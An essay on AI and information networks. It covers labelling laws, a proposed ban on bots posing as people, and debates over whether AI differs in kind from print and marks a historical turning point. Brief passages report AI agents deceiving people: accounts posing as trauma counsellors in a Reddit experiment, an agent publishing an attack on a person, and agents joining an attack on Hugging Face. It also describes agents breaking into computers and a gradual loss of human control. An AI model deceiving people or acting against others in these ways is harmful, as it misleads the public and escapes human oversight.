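Content Credentials work only if camera makers, software companies and platforms cooperate, and platforms have often failed to do so. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms that year and found that about 30 per cent were correctly labelled.

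These tests came before the European Union's new labelling rules, so platforms may do better now. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion videos. That figure doesn't show what share of AI-made videos TikTok has missed.

### What labelling laws require

Governments have begun to require marking and labelling. The EU, China and California had all adopted general labelling laws by December 2026, but the laws differ in whom and what they cover.

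| Place | Main dates | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026, and 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | AI providers, and businesses and professionals who use AI | Providers mark text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them. Professional users label deepfakes and some text. |
| China | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users who post AI content | Services add hidden marks to files and visible labels where content could mislead. Platforms check for marks, and users declare AI content. |
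| California | 2 August 2026, and 1 January 2027 for large platforms | Makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, then platforms | Makers put hidden marks in images, video and sound, offer visible labels and provide a free detection tool. |

According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation amending the EU's AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, but the transparency duties in Article 50 still applied from 2 August. The only exception, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), was that providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, a deadline that has now passed.

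The EU's rule on text comes closest to regulating autonomous publication. Businesses and professionals must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Hamit reports that checking only spelling, grammar or formatting doesn't count as review. If the editor's automatic page is a business, she must label the story about the fire or have someone check it properly, and so must each business that publishes a rewritten version.

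The rule thus gives publishers a reason to keep a person who can be held responsible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a reader can't tell whether an unlabelled article had a careful editor or a publisher who ignored the law. The rule also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

About 190 companies and organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice by the end of July. Signing is a promise to comply and does not show that a signatory has complied. The first draft of the code already rejected reliance on any single technique and combined visible labels with hidden marks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Draft Code Of Practice On AI Labelling And Transparency*. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* warns that national authorities may interpret the law differently, although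 companies that follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance.

China gives platforms a larger role. A platform that finds a hidden mark must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user declares that the content is AI-made, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected to be AI-generated. A service may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep records for at least six months.

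California's law doesn't cover text, so an image of the warehouse fire could need a hidden mark there, while an invented written report of the same fire would not.

### A ban on bots that pose as people

In *Nexus*, Harari proposes the simpler rule that governments should ban machines from posing as people. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in comparing fake people to counterfeit money. Governments punish counterfeiters because money becomes useless once nobody can trust it, and Harari thinks public conversation depends on trust in the same way. He would still allow an AI doctor or teacher to talk to people, as long as it identifies itself as an AI.

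The EU has adopted part of this idea by requiring providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. California has had a narrower law since 2019, which forbids using undisclosed bots to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

A ban is hard to enforce if nobody recognises the bots. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a debating community on Reddit. Some accounts posed as trauma counsellors or victims of abuse. The community's rules required people to disclose AI content, but the researchers reported that no user had voiced suspicion that AI wrote the comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards.

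Platforms could instead require proof that a person owns each account. That would make large networks of fake accounts more expensive, but it could also expose whistleblowers and dissidents who rely on anonymity. A verified user could still paste in text from a chatbot, so the requirement would mainly restrict agents that run their own accounts. It would not affect an agent that openly identifies itself as a machine, or the recommender system that determines how many people see its posts.

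## Whether AI differs in kind from earlier media

A ban on bots that pose as people makes sense only for a medium that people can mistake for a participant. Harari believes AI is a participant. If so, it differs in kind from print and broadcasting, regardless of its speed or scale, because it can do things they cannot. The political scientist Henry Farrell and several colleagues disagree, placing today's AI in a long line of inventions, including print, markets and bureaucracies, that help people use what others know.

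### Harari's argument

Harari, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, uses the Bible as an example. Gutenberg's printing press could copy the Bible, but it could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book. AI can do both, so Harari concludes that "AI isn't a tool—it is an agent". Harari develops the argument in a chapter of *Nexus* about how computers differ from printing presses. It runs roughly as follows:

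1. Earlier information technologies copied or carried what people had made.
2. People therefore had to decide what to make and what to pass on.
3. AI can make decisions and create new ideas by itself.
4. Anything that can do this is a member of the information network. A technology that only carries messages is a channel between members.
5. Earlier chains of communication always needed people, because one document cannot read another or write a new one. Computers can form chains that contain no people.
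6. AI therefore differs in kind from all earlier information technologies, and people may lose power to it.

*Nexus* gives a hypothetical example of computers acting on each other's information with no people involved. One computer writes a false news story and posts it. A second identifies the story as false, deletes it and warns other computers to block it. A third treats this activity as the start of a political crisis and sells shares. Other trading programs also sell, and the market falls before anyone notices.

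Harari's argument requires machines to be intelligent but not conscious. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and consciousness as the ability to have feelings such as pain and love.

The claim about power goes further than the rest. GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari*, a report on a public interview, quotes Harari as calling AI "the first technology in history that can take power away from us". But a network can gain members without existing members losing power, as when an office hires clerks. Whether people lose power to AI systems depends on what the systems do and who can overrule them.

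### Models as social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes large models as a new kind of cultural and social technology, and rejects the idea that they are intelligent agents or will become agents simply by growing larger. A cultural technology, such as writing or a library, gives people access to information that others have recorded. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, is a systematic way of organising relations among people.

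Farrell and colleagues contrast language models with intelligent agents. People and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs as evidence arrives and set themselves new goals. A language model only predicts text, and they argue that it has no conception of truth. It also depends on people: they wrote the training text, tens of thousands of paid workers rated the model's answers, and users supply the prompts. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

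On this view, chatbots seem like agents because people have often received information through invented characters. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. People also talk about markets and states as if they had minds.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of the article's four authors, makes the point more bluntly on his website. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he compares models to the card catalogues that once led library users to books. He considers fear of an uncontrollable AI about as sensible as nightmares about those catalogues going feral. He argues that a model told to be an agent merely produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

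Farrell and colleagues think AI's similarity to print and markets makes its potential impact greater, because those technologies helped to transform whole societies.

### Coarse-graining

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, an American research centre on free speech, Farrell and Shalizi explain that markets, bureaucracies and models all produce coarse-grainings. These are simplified representations that keep some features of a complex reality and discard the rest. They are lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the discarded details from the representation alone.

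One of their examples is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Buyers in a national market could not inspect every load, so the trade sorted grain into a few grades that buyers could order without seeing the grain. The owners of grain elevators (large storage buildings) bought from farmers and profited from the differences between loads of the same grade.

Suppose, for example, that the top grade of wheat allows up to 2 per cent dirt. An elevator owner buys 200 tonnes of top-grade wheat with 1 per cent dirt and 100 tonnes of cheaper wheat with 4 per cent. The mixed 300 tonnes contain 6 tonnes of dirt, or exactly 2 per cent, so he can sell it all at the top price. Grading saved buyers a great deal of work, but it let elevator owners keep a gain that came from the farmers' cleaner wheat. The farmers felt cheated and had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system harmed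 them.

The same analysis applies to other social technologies:

| Technology | What it summarises | Summary | What the summary can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | the costs, needs and plans of many buyers and sellers | a price | harm to others, such as carbon emissions |
| Central bank | a whole economy | a few statistics, such as inflation | the instability in housing that led to the 2008 financial crisis |
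| Recommender system | users' behaviour and the available posts | lists of numbers for users and posts | interests that a user has never shown online |
| Language model | the writing of a vast number of people | internal numbers that predict text | rare or new cases, and who said what |

Farrell and Shalizi think the important questions are which details a system loses and who gains or suffers as a result. Both questions are harder to answer for language models. A farmer could at least read the definition of a grade, but nobody can list everything that a language model's internal numbers leave out.

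Farrell and Shalizi also name Harari among the writers who claim that AI greatly strengthens dictatorships. They reply that officials can deceive AI just as they have deceived their superiors. If China's leaders judged provincial officials by reports from a language model, those officials would have good reason to fill its sources with flattering documents. Farrell and Shalizi don't predict who would win that contest.

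### Where the two sides draw the line

The table compares five media by what the technology itself does, leaving out the work of the people who run it.

| Medium | Originates content | Selects content | Answers the individual | Acts without a person | Learns from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print | No | No | No | No | No |
| Broadcasting | No | No | No | Only by playing a schedule that people set | No |
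| Ranked feed | No | Yes | Partly: it shows each user a different order but can't reply | Yes, when it ranks posts | Yes, as new responses change its predictions |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually only after a person asks | Mostly when developers retrain the model |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone has started it | During a task, through its notes, and otherwise through retraining |

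Harari places the break with earlier media between broadcasting and ranked feeds. In his account, Facebook's software was already making its own decisions in Myanmar, years before chatbots could write a convincing article. AI that creates original content and passes information between computers without people is even less like print, but he already considered the ranking software different in kind.

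Farrell and colleagues draw the line much lower in the table. They group feeds and chatbots with print because both reorganise what people have written or done, however impressive the output. Beyond the line they place systems that can investigate the world, revise their beliefs and choose new goals. In their 2025 article, they accept that engineers might build such a system some day but consider existing ones very far from it. The two camps therefore disagree about feeds and chatbots mainly because they mean different things by "agent". They disagree more substantially about the last row, where software acts over many steps.

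### Objections to Harari

A reviewer of Harari's book in the magazine *Barcelona Metròpolis* objects that AI depends on goals that people set. Without a goal, the reviewer writes, AI is as useful as a computer showing a screensaver.

Most present systems pursue goals that people give them, but that doesn't make them mere tools. Soldiers and employees also pursue goals set by others, and they still decide how to do so. Facebook's executives asked for engagement without asking for outrage. OpenAI gave its agents test tasks, but nobody told them to start a message board. The objection that people still set the goals is stronger against the claim that AI transfers power to machines, since the power may go to those people instead.

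Corporations present a different problem, because they were non-human members of information networks long before computers existed. The English East India Company owned property, signed treaties, commanded an army and outlived its founders. It pursued profit in ways no single shareholder had chosen. By Harari's fourth premise, it was a member of the network rather than a channel.

A defender of Harari can reply that a corporation could do nothing without people. A clerk had to write each letter and a soldier had to obey each order, and any of them could refuse, warn others or testify afterwards. An AI agent can write and send a message without such a person. On this view, AI agents are the first non-human members that don't need a person for any particular step.

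Harari's case also benefits from comparing AI with the printing press, which only copies information. Markets create new information in the form of prices. Usually no single person sets a price, yet it can close a mine or start a shortage. His first premise therefore holds for ordinary media but not for social technologies such as markets. But a market can produce only prices and quantities, so it can't defend a price in an argument or write a commentary on the Bible.

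Chains of computers are not new either, as the trading programs in the Flash Crash show. The only new part of Harari's fifth premise is that language models extend such chains to any subject people can put into words.

### Objections to the social-technology view

The article in *Science* is about models and explicitly distinguishes them from more agent-like systems. Since then, developers have built agents by running models in loops with tools. One such agent apparently published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, and hundreds of others joined an attack on Hugging Face. Shalizi's comparison to a card catalogue hardly applies to these cases, because a card catalogue can't open an account or send a message.

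His point about prompts is also weaker for an agent than for a chatbot. A model playing a burglar in a story produces only words, but if a program carries out those words as commands, a real door opens whether or not the model intended anything.

Shalizi says that language models lack goals even in the limited sense in which a thermostat has one. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off until the two match. An AI agent repairing a computer program corrects itself in the same way. It runs a test, reads the error message, changes the code and runs the test again until the program passes. Shalizi may be right about the model alone, but by his own standard the whole agent has a goal.

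Training has also changed. The first stage teaches a model to reproduce patterns in human text, as Farrell and colleagues say. Developers then reward many models for succeeding at tasks, such as solving a problem with a checkable answer, which can produce behaviour that was rare or absent in the original text. OpenAI's mathematical proofs are a difficult case for the idea that models give access to what others have recorded, because their results are new, although they build on published methods.

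Farrell and Shalizi respond to some of this in their 2026 essay. They argue that any successor of today's systems will still be a statistical model that performs well on average and worse in unusual cases. They also cite research suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason. These are reasons to doubt that such systems would be competent agents, but not that they could be agents at all. Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to test their approach against rival accounts, so the essay is better evidence that their approach is fruitful than that the others are wrong.

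Their view fits some agents well. On Moltbook, agents followed a checklist that people could edit, and the agents' religions and manifestos may have reproduced patterns from human forums. An agent's independence depends heavily on its files, tools and rewards.

### A medium that answers back

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a reader who questions a written text only gets the same words back. Print and broadcasting had the same limit, since readers could write to the author and listeners could ring the studio, but a person had to reply. A chatbot can reply without a person. A series of experiments compared how persuasive chatbots and skilled people are.

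*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

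| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Before the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost.

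The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message on average and began replying in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner gave them false information. A publisher or broadcaster can be equally wrong, but editors can check an article once for all its readers. The model composes new claims for each person, which nobody else may ever see.

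The difference was larger in fundraising. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. Participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger, typically for 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention.

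These results show a difference of degree between AI and people, since the advantage vanished at human speed. No group read a leaflet containing the same claims, so the results don't show how AI differs from print. The benefit of answering people individually may come more from supplying facts when they have questions than from knowing their psychology. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results on tailored messages. One study found them clearly more persuasive, while a large later study found that tailoring had only small effects and attributed persuasion to the large number of facts instead.

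The AI also argued for whatever position the researchers gave it. Hackenburg and colleagues think the consequences are hard to predict. Such systems could strengthen powerful groups that can afford the best models, or the companies that decide what their models argue for. If persuasion becomes cheap, the systems could instead help small charities compete with richer rivals. All of these possibilities concern relations among people, which fits the social-technology view, even though the medium can do something new.

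### Positions in between

Several researchers avoid classifying AI as either a tool or an independent mind. In 2023, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues introduced the term "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate. They started from the theory of cultural evolution, in which ideas and practices vary, pass from person to person, and survive or disappear. Machines now take part in all three processes. As *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes it, generative models add new variants, recommender systems alter the networks through which people learn from each other, and both affect which variants become common.

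These processes closely match the writing, transmitting and selecting in Harari's claim, but the theory doesn't require deciding whether AI is an agent. A genetic mutation can change a species without any intention behind it, and a phrase that a machine produces by accident can change a language in the same way. *Technohybridism* (2026), which draws on both machine culture and the social-technology view, treats machine-written language as a new input to ordinary language change. People and institutions still help determine which expressions become normal.

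Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, asked when a strategy found by a machine becomes a lasting part of human culture. They proposed that the strategy must be hard for people to discover, possible for them to learn and recognisably better than what they already do. In an experiment and a simulation that met these conditions, people passed the machine's strategies on and preserved them. This suggests that machines can have a lasting effect on human culture while people still understand and choose what they adopt. The study does not cover ideas that spread because software promotes them.

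The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes the word "agent" more literally, describing AI as agency without intelligence. In a 2004 paper, he and Jeff Sanders gave three criteria for an agent:

- It is interactive, so it and its surroundings affect each other.
- It is autonomous, so it can change its state without an immediate outside cause.
- It is adaptable, so it can change the rules by which it responds.

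A printed book meets none of Floridi's three criteria for agency. A chatbot is interactive, and an agent that runs on a timer and rewrites its own instructions plausibly meets all three. Floridi can therefore agree with Harari that AI acts, and with Farrell that it doesn't understand. But his criteria are undemanding. Some software met them long before language models, so agency in this sense can't by itself show that AI is something new.

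Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* article, has also moved towards a middle position. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) still describes AI as a cultural and social technology rather than a humanlike mind. But it also calls the same model both an instrument for reading culture and "a new actor rewriting it", and acknowledges that these roles are in mild tension.

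Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that a model can change the culture it is used to predict. For example, researchers might use a model to forecast next year's political arguments while campaigns use the same model to write them. They compare this to the uncertainty principle in physics, saying that more precise descriptions of a culture go with worse predictions of where it is heading. Unlike the physical principle, which is a mathematical result with an exact limit, theirs is a conjecture about a tendency.

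In *AI is (not) the new*, the Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) offer a way to check comparisons such as Harari's between AI and the printing press. They ask where in human practice a technology acts, by what principle it organises its material and through what mechanism it does so. They apply these questions to finding information. A catalogue and a language model both help people find things out, but a catalogue points to a separate source, which the reader then opens, while a model generates an answer from patterns across many sources. Shalizi's comparison of a language model to a card catalogue therefore fits the model's purpose well but its organising principle poorly.

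Qadri and colleagues distinguish structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on human choices. In AI, they consider the weakened link between an answer and its sources structural, and think that search tools and citations only partly restore it. In print, they consider identical copies structural and the division of the Catholic Church contingent.

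The distinction is useful but hard to apply. The historian Adrian Johns has argued that early printed books varied a good deal and that reliable copies depended on the work of printers and booksellers. If so, even print's most basic effect was partly contingent. Qadri and colleagues accept that people can dispute where the line falls, and ask whether AI's opacity is unavoidable or results from too little investment in studying models.

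### Which differences are of kind

AI can do three things that print and broadcasting cannot. It can write on almost any subject without a person composing the text, reply to an individual, and take a series of actions in response to what it reads. These are differences in kind, because a faster printing press still could not do any of them. Software that selects content also differed in kind from print, but it came years earlier, so the change from earlier media happened in stages.

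Other differences are a matter of degree. AI persuades strangers better than experts do because it writes more in less time. Its summaries of human knowledge lose information, as encyclopedias and prices also do, and it adds to a body of text that was already too large for anyone to read. AI does differ in kind from corporations and markets, but more narrowly than Harari suggests. A network can now include members that use language and act without a person at each step.

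How dangerous AI is does not depend on whether it differs in kind from earlier media. An AI agent may differ in kind from every earlier medium and still do little harm, for example if it only posts dull comments. In Maoist China, provincial statistics, which had no goals and made no decisions, exaggerated harvests, and the central authorities took crops as surplus when there was no surplus. Farrell and Shalizi cite an estimate that more than 30 million people starved.

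Whether AI differs in kind from earlier media affects which remedies are suitable. Farrell and colleagues point out that societies tempered earlier technologies with editors, peer review, libel laws and deposit insurance, all of which took hard work to create and maintain. Harari likewise puts his hope in institutions that correct themselves. Such institutions are suited to dealing with false reports, biased summaries and concentrated ownership. They are often too slow when an AI agent is breaking into another company's computers, because a person or an automated system has to stop the agent while it is still running.

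## Whether this is a turning point in history

Harari believes both that AI differs in kind from earlier media and that its arrival divides history in two. The second belief does not follow from the first. To count as a turning point, a change should pass three tests:

- It lastingly alters who or what shapes events.
- People can't easily reverse it.
- Historians can trace it to this cause rather than to something else that happened at the same time.

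A change can be different in kind from what came before and still fail the first test. Thomas Edison's phonograph, built in 1877, let people record a sound and play it back for the first time. It created a new industry, but much the same governments, churches and companies went on shaping events.

A change of degree can pass all three. Scribes could copy any text that a printer could, only more slowly. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden's *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009) estimates that Western Europe produced about 3 million printed books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it produced in the fourteenth century. Many historians regard print as a turning point because of this increase in output.

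### Harari's case for a break

*‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Harari warned of "the end of the period dominated by human beings" at a London festival in September 2023. He expected AI to absorb human culture within years and start producing its own. He conceded that people had also feared steam engines and aeroplanes and that "in the end it was okay". But industrial societies needed a century or more of failed experiments, in which he included imperialism, communism and Nazism, and he doubted that humanity would survive another such round.

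He developed the argument in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), it runs roughly as follows:

1. People conquered the world because words let them persuade millions of strangers to cooperate.
2. If thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people.
3. AI will therefore take over anything made of words.
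4. Laws, books and religions are made of words, so AI will take them over.
5. AI can also make decisions, so it could soon run a company or file a lawsuit with no person behind it.

The last step led Harari to ask the leaders in the audience whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, sue and hold other rights. Companies have this status, as do some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Until now, he said, human executives or trustees have made their decisions.

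The speech mixes predictions with arguments. Harari predicts that "soon most of the words in our minds will originate in a machine", and researchers could test part of this by recording what people read and hear. His claim about laws and religions is a conditional argument that if laws are made of words, then AI will take over the legal system. Even if this argument fails, AI could take over much legal work for another reason, such as its low cost.

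### From good words to power over institutions

The argument depends on the phrase "made of words". A chatbot might write a better tax law than any ministry, but nobody would owe tax under it until a parliament passed it. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some utterances, such as sentencing a prisoner or marrying a couple, work only if the right person makes them under an accepted procedure. A visitor to a courtroom can't sentence a prisoner, even by reading out a flawless judgment.

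Harari's main example is Judaism, which he says gives ultimate authority to words in books. He asks what happens when the greatest expert on those books is an AI. A story in the Talmud suggests that superior knowledge alone would not let an AI overrule the rabbis. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about the ritual purity of an oven, and a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands despite the voice.

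Farrell and Shalizi argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that government offices can face goals with no common measure, so no calculation can find the correct balance between them. In the 1930s, for example, America's Work Projects Administration had to balance projects that would revive the economy against immediate help for the unemployed. An AI can propose a balance, but someone still has to decide whose interests matter more, and officials at every level keep adjusting such decisions as they carry them out.

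AI could gain power over an institution without formal authority. A judge who signs forty machine-drafted rulings a day without reading them keeps her title while the software decides the cases. This would be an example of the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A parliament could also grant AI systems legal personhood in a single vote. Nobody voted on this for social media, but Harari notes that bots have acted as persons there for at least ten years.

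AI's skill with words therefore gives it power over an institution only if people grant it authority or stop checking its work. Harari's question to the leaders implies that they still have a choice, which is hard to reconcile with his unqualified claim that AI will take over everything made of words.

Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, raised a different doubt. She said that people still enjoy the Olympics although cars are faster than any sprinter, and that she would value a book by Harari more than one by an AI. Harari replied with the example of an investor choosing between a human adviser with a moving life story and a machine that gives better advice. His example fits services that people judge by results. Law and religion are probably closer to Tracey's example, since people accept a verdict or a blessing partly because of who gives it.

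### How print changed Europe

Print is a good test of such claims because historians have had more than five centuries to observe its effects. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that the press transformed European thought and that other historians had largely overlooked this. Scribes introduced new errors with each copy, so texts tended to get worse. A printer could give hundreds of scholars the same text, hear from them about mistakes and correct the next edition. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius improved his atlas of 1570 using corrections and maps that readers sent him. Eisenstein thought that the Reformation and modern science depended on these changes.

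Adrian Johns, in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), replied that the press did not in itself make books reliable. Pirates reprinted books with alterations, and a reader in seventeenth-century London could not assume that the named author had approved the text. People had to build trust in print. The Stationers' Company, London's book trade guild, kept a register of who had the right to print each title and searched printers' premises. When the two historians debated in 2002, Eisenstein maintained that manuscripts had varied far more than printed books. Johns did not deny that print had been hugely important, but he held that people had made the print revolution and could have made a different one.

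East Asia offers some support for Johns. Chinese printers were using carved woodblocks by the ninth century, and Korean printers cast metal type before Gutenberg did, but no Reformation followed. Evidence from Europe supports a limited version of Eisenstein's view. The economist Jared Rubin estimated in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Because printers might have chosen cities that were already more open to new ideas, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, which affected how early a press arrived.

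Even so, some of the most important effects took centuries:

| Date | Event | Years after Gutenberg's Bible |
|---|---|---|
| about 1455 | Gutenberg completes his Bible | 0 |
| about 1487 | A printer issues *The Hammer of the Witches*, a handbook for witch hunters | 32 |
| 1517 | Martin Luther's theses begin the Reformation | 62 |
| 1543 | Copernicus publishes his theory that the Earth moves round the Sun | 88 |
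| 1605 | The first printed weekly newspaper appears in Strasbourg | 150 |
| 1665 | The first scientific journals appear in Paris and London | 210 |
| 1710 | Britain passes the first modern copyright law | 255 |

Printers could spread a dangerous book within a generation, while the institutions that sorted good information from bad took much longer to develop. In *Nexus*, Harari similarly credits scientific institutions, rather than the press, with the scientific revolution, so he can't argue that AI will transform society simply because print did. His case depends on the claim that AI, unlike a press, acts by itself.

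The media historian Brian Winston doubted that media have sharp revolutions. His *Media Technology and Society* (1998) follows inventions from the telegraph to the internet and argues that each grew out of a long line of earlier devices and spread only when society had a use for it, while established interests limited the disruption. Television fits this pattern. John Logie Baird demonstrated a working system in 1926, but most American homes had no set until the mid-1950s.

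Winston's pattern is evidence against a sudden break, but a slow change can still be a turning point. AI has also spread faster than television did. Dolezal and colleagues estimate that it reached about a third of new websites within three years of ChatGPT's release.

### The long Industrial Revolution

Farrell and Shalizi accept that history contains a break as large as the one Harari describes, but they date it much earlier. AI enthusiasts often speak of the Singularity, a moment when machines surpass people and transform the human condition. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi write that the Singularity "began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution".

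Around 1800, the world had roughly a billion people, most of whom worked on the land. It now has more than eight billion, and average income has risen more than tenfold. Farrell and Shalizi stress that this growth required large bureaucracies, national markets, schools and censuses as well as machines. These institutions let strangers combine what they knew. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as another such institution, and so as another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution".

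This account is compatible with a turning point, because a long process can contain several. Farrell and Shalizi allow that AI might prove comparable to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, and few historians would call the arrival of democracy a minor stage. The account is also hard to refute, because any change since 1800, however large, can count as one more stage unless someone says what would end the process. One reasonable candidate is the replacement of people inside the institutions, since in every stage so far people have staffed the offices, run the companies and cast the votes.

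### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect AI to change society slowly. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products, a person or firm deciding to adopt those products, and the products spreading through society. That spread may require new laws, new habits and differently organised companies, and they expect it to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

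Electric factories show how this can happen. Narayanan described them in a July 2026 conference talk, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In a steam-powered factory, gears and belts carried power from one large engine to every machine. Owners first tried just replacing the steam engine with electric power, which did not work. It took them 40 years to learn that electricity could go wherever they wanted it, so they could rearrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

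Narayanan expects the equivalent reorganisation for AI to take decades and says it has not really begun, even in programming. One obstacle is reliability. He and his colleagues found that the reliability of leading models rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose dramatically.

He calls AI "normal" but also transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. By the three tests, then, he too is predicting a turning point, though one that takes decades and leaves people in charge. He disagrees with Harari much more about its speed and outcome than about its importance.

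Several critics object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may come gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that if machines can eventually replace people in much of what they do, the result is not normal, however slowly it arrives.

Narayanan compares the future worker to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. He thinks a world where AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI reliably did what people wanted, and he calls for laws and politics to prevent it. He therefore advocates continuity as well as predicting it. Like Harari at Davos, he asks people not to hand over authority to AI.

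AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress. Data on ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can support either side. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showing that less than 1 per cent of free users and less than 7 per cent of paying users chose these models on a given day. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to reasoning automatically for some questions, and Altman reported that the shares rose to 7 and 24 per cent within days. Few people had changed their habits to get better answers, but OpenAI could change what millions of them used by altering a default.

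Narayanan has become more cautious about ruling out a break from the usual patterns. The O'Reilly article quotes an earlier statement that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would be no exception. In his 2026 talk, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, which he said recursive self-improvement might cause. He still denies that any event in a laboratory could put everyone out of work at once. A new medical treatment, for example, would need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

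The argument that AI will spread slowly also applies mainly to its benefits. The journalist Derek Thompson praises the original essay and accepts that the economic evidence so far fits it, but he worries about dangers that even developers don't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in their reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adapt. They want governments to strengthen defences throughout society, because they think attempts to stop dangerous AI from becoming available would be costly and easy to get around.

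This concession is important for information networks. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electricity, but someone can publish a thousand machine-written pages without a new building, law or staff. Editors, courts and schools have to reorganise to deal with those pages, which is slow. If Narayanan is right about how long that takes, machine-written material could circulate for decades before institutions learn to handle it, as printed material did.

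### Digital information and evolution

A few writers place AI in a much longer history. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight changes that reorganised life, including the origins of chromosomes, complex cells and human language. They emphasised new ways of storing and passing on information. In many of these transitions, things that had reproduced separately could then reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, for instance, descend from free-living bacteria but can't survive outside a cell.

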